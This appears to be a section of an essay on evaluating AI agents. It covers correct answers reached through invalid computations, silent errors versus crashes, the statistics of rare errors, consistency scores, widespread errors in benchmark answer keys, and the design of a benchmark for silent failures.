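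### Right answers from wrong computations

Most benchmarks check only the final answer, which can be right by luck. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into SQL database queries. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and 11:00 comes before 2:05 in alphabetical order, so a query that sorts the times as text would miss an eleven-minute lap. The data contained no lap that revealed this mistake, so the faulty method could still get full marks. Jin and Zhu added an invented eleven-minute lap to expose it. They had to change the data in this way for 6 of the 100 questions they examined.

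Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tried to measure how often this happens. In their definition, a trace has integrity if it meets seven conditions:

- It states the computation explicitly.
- Someone can execute it.
- It uses only tables and columns that exist.
- Its operations match the request.
- Running it again gives the same result.
- The final answer follows from it.
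- A reviewer can inspect it.

Their main measure is the share of correct answers that come with an invalid trace:

CAIT rate = correct answers with an invalid trace / all correct answers

Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark's Mini-Dev set. The model answered them under three sets of instructions: write the query directly, summarise the steps in words first, or first fill in a "contract" listing the tables, filters and calculations it planned to use. A program then compared each query with the benchmark's reference query and rejected those that did not run, used columns that don't exist, or had a missing filter, wrong join or wrong calculation.

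| Instructions | Correct answers | Of these, with an invalid trace | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

About half of the correct answers therefore failed the check. The true share of wrong computations is probably lower, because different queries can answer the same question and the program rejects valid ones it can't match to the reference. There were so few correct answers that the differences between the three sets of instructions could easily be due to chance.

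The check was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Of the 122 queries that passed it across the three conditions, 91 gave an answer that the benchmark counted as wrong. Errors in the reference queries may explain part of this, since Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. The experiment shows that an answer can be right when the computation is wrong, and the reverse, but it doesn't reliably measure how often either happens.

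### Equal scores, different risks

An accuracy score also counts a crash and a silent error as the same failure. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Crashes | 18 | 2 |
| Silent errors | 2 | 18 |
| Share of delivered answers that are wrong | 2 of 82 (2.4%) | 18 of 98 (18.4%) |

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, Agents A and B are both 80 percent accurate, but Agent A has 18 crashes and two silent errors, while Agent B has two crashes and 18 silent errors. Someone who relies on a delivered answer is over seven times as likely to be misled by Agent B. If it takes one hour to redo a crashed task by hand and 50 hours to repair the consequences of a silent error, Agent A's failures take 118 hours to fix and Agent B's take 902. A third agent with 70 correct answers, 29 crashes and one silent error would rank last by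 accuracy, although its failures would take the least time to fix, at 79 hours.

MarkovSim's score of 16 out of 18 combines one wrong result, the stress with the wrong sign, and one run that ended without a result. In that run, a unit mismatch between two steps was noticed late, and the agent damaged the model while trying to repair it. CMBAgent's average score of 0.15 without documentation, in *Plausible but Wrong*, also combines missing output and inaccurate curves.

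### Rare errors and long tasks

An agent that makes no silent errors in a test may still make them at a low rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a flawless test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 flawless trials, the silent error rate could still be 3 percent. Someone who runs 1,000 such calculations a month might then get about 30 silent errors. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 flawless trials. The battery simulation by Park and colleagues takes about twelve hours per run, so 3,000 runs would take one graphics processor more than four years.

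The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do. Running one task 3,000 times gives little evidence about other tasks. Lei and colleagues saw one silent error in 18 runs, which is compatible with a rate from 0.1 to 27 percent, even if the three runs of each problem count as independent.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, a 50-step task is entirely right only about 61 percent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. For a 95 percent chance of success, each step has to be right 99.9 percent of the time, and confirming that rate for a single kind of step would again take about 3,000 trials without an error.

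This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that no later step corrects them. If instead a tenth of the tasks are difficult, and the agent gets 10 percent of the steps wrong in those and none wrong in the rest, the average is still one error per 100 steps, but about 90 percent of the tasks come out right. A user therefore needs to know how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

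### Consistency across attempts and versions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual accuracy and a strict score, which is the chance that a model answers all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

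| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five models with the highest strict scores, listed first in the table, answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on one attempt but averaged 86 percent on the strict score. Small differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one attempt but by 29 on the strict score. Hamdi and colleagues found a similar gap between Pass@3 and Pass^3 in engineering programs.

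If all 16 attempts were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy of 95.6 percent would lead to a strict score of only 49 percent. Its actual score was much higher, at 80.5 percent, because the model usually gave the same verdict when it received the same question again. It answered a given version correctly all four times in 93.8 percent of cases. If the four versions were independent, this rate would give a strict score of 77.4 percent (0.938 to the fourth power), close to the actual score.

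Success on one version was thus only weak evidence that the model would succeed on the next. When asked the identical question again, however, a model often repeated the same mistake. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Rewording a question might expose these errors, which repeated runs alone would not.

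These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. In addition, about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But many of the errors were hard to notice. In 40 percent of the cases a judging model examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

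### Errors in the answer keys

Benchmarks contain silent errors too. One question in Spider 2.0-Snow, another database benchmark that Jin and Zhu audited, asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query enters the latitude first in a function that takes the longitude first, so it looks up a place in northern Ukraine, and an agent that gets the order right is marked wrong.

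*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the program that calculated the reference answers for a benchmark on tax rules ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Restoring this step changed 27 of the 300 answers. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports an impossible probability in the answer key of SciBench, a set of science problems. The key gives a 90 percent chance that two events both happen, although one of them has only a 50 percent chance of happening. The right answer is 40 percent. Another SciBench problem has the answer 27 or 113 kilojoules per mole, depending on how the reader interprets the unit of one input. These values differ by a factor of about 4.2, the number of joules in a calorie.

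Missing conventions were the largest group of defects in SciCode, with 77 of 262. One of the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues repaired required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Recent audits have found errors in a large share of the problems in some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 mathematics problems and removed 12.

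| Benchmark | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Errors in 263 of 498 questions (53%) |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public answers (63%) |
| SciCode | Defects that reject correct solutions in 58 of 64 problems (91%) |
| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | Defects in at least 86 of 202 questions (43%) |
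| RuleArena Tax | Wrong reference answers to 27 of 300 questions (9%) |

Correcting a benchmark can change both scores and rankings. On SciCode's individual subproblems, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60 percent to 84–98 percent after correction. Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on complete problems in the original version but sixth in the corrected one.

Marking programs rejected some correct answers even though the key was right, as with the numbers in scientific notation mentioned earlier. In one physics benchmark, a program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had it in the equivalent form √6P/18.

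Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 cases in six physics benchmarks to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to faulty marking and only 19 to the model. But in four of the six benchmarks, they examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers that those benchmarks had accepted.

The wrong answers that matter most for silent errors are those a benchmark accepts, and Jin and Zhu's audit gives a rare estimate of their number. They corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and regraded 16 agents. On average, 16 answers per agent changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Some of these changes occurred because Jin and Zhu had also clarified the question. In other cases, the agent had received credit for making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, such as counting duplicates.

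Errors in the answer key also limit how small an error rate a benchmark can measure. If 1 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect agent appears to fail 1 percent of the time. Distinguishing it from an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks requires examining every disagreement with the key by hand.

### A benchmark for silent failures

A benchmark could measure silent failures directly if it recorded two things about every delivered answer, whether it is right and whether the agent warned the user:

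| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Useful answer | False alarm |
| Wrong answer | Silent error | Flagged error |

A benchmark for silent failures would count crashes and refusals separately from silent errors and publish all the counts, because reporting only silent errors would reward an agent that attaches a warning to everything.

Kelly and colleagues already do part of this. They separate wrong answers, which made up 95 percent of failed attempts, from refusals and answers that ran out of space. They also had a model look for expressions of doubt in wrong answers. It found them in 39 percent of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second judging model found lower rates but the same order. Nobody checked the correct answers for doubt, so it isn't clear whether models express it more often when they are wrong.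 *K-Bench* (2026), which grades agents on scientists' real requests, labels each type of failure separately, including invented results and misread data, such as values in the wrong unit.

A tester can plant an error to see whether an agent notices it. For example, a weather file could label pressures in hectopascals as pascals, with a correctly labeled copy as a control. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes planting errors in physics papers, such as a flipped sign or a formula used outside its valid range. It warns that testers must confirm that each planted change really is an error. Asking a model for a general review of a paper also partly tests how readily it objects to anything.

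Zhou built a benchmark of this kind for scientific code, with 65 planted defects, such as confusing degrees with radians, and 69 control changes that were meant to be sound. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and a reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, usually because it considered their tests inadequate. Most of these objections concerned real weaknesses in the controls. Zhou had another model check whether each rejection of a defect named the planted fault, and 44 of the 46 did. Without this check, a reviewer that rejects nearly everything would appear very good at finding faults.

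Each task should also come in several equivalent versions, with different units, column orders or wording. Kelly and colleagues do this with their groups of four, and Shi and colleagues do it with data files. The tester has to confirm that the model receives the changes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a set of formatting changes to two benchmarks that had no effect because the scoring program built its own version of each question, so a model tested this way would look perfectly consistent.

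Running each version several times would separate occasional errors from consistent ones. Someone would then have to inspect the traces, even for correct answers, because an answer reached by luck looks the same as one reached by sound work. In *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of high-precision tasks in gravitational-wave astronomy, fixed scripts search the agents' traces for problems and assign each one to one of seven stages, from understanding the task to reporting the result. *PRBench* lists failure to investigate silent errors as a separate category.

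The largest obstacle is probably the number of runs required. If one agent makes silent errors in 2 percent of its tasks and another in 4 percent, the difference matters to users, but a tester would need about 1,100 independent runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.
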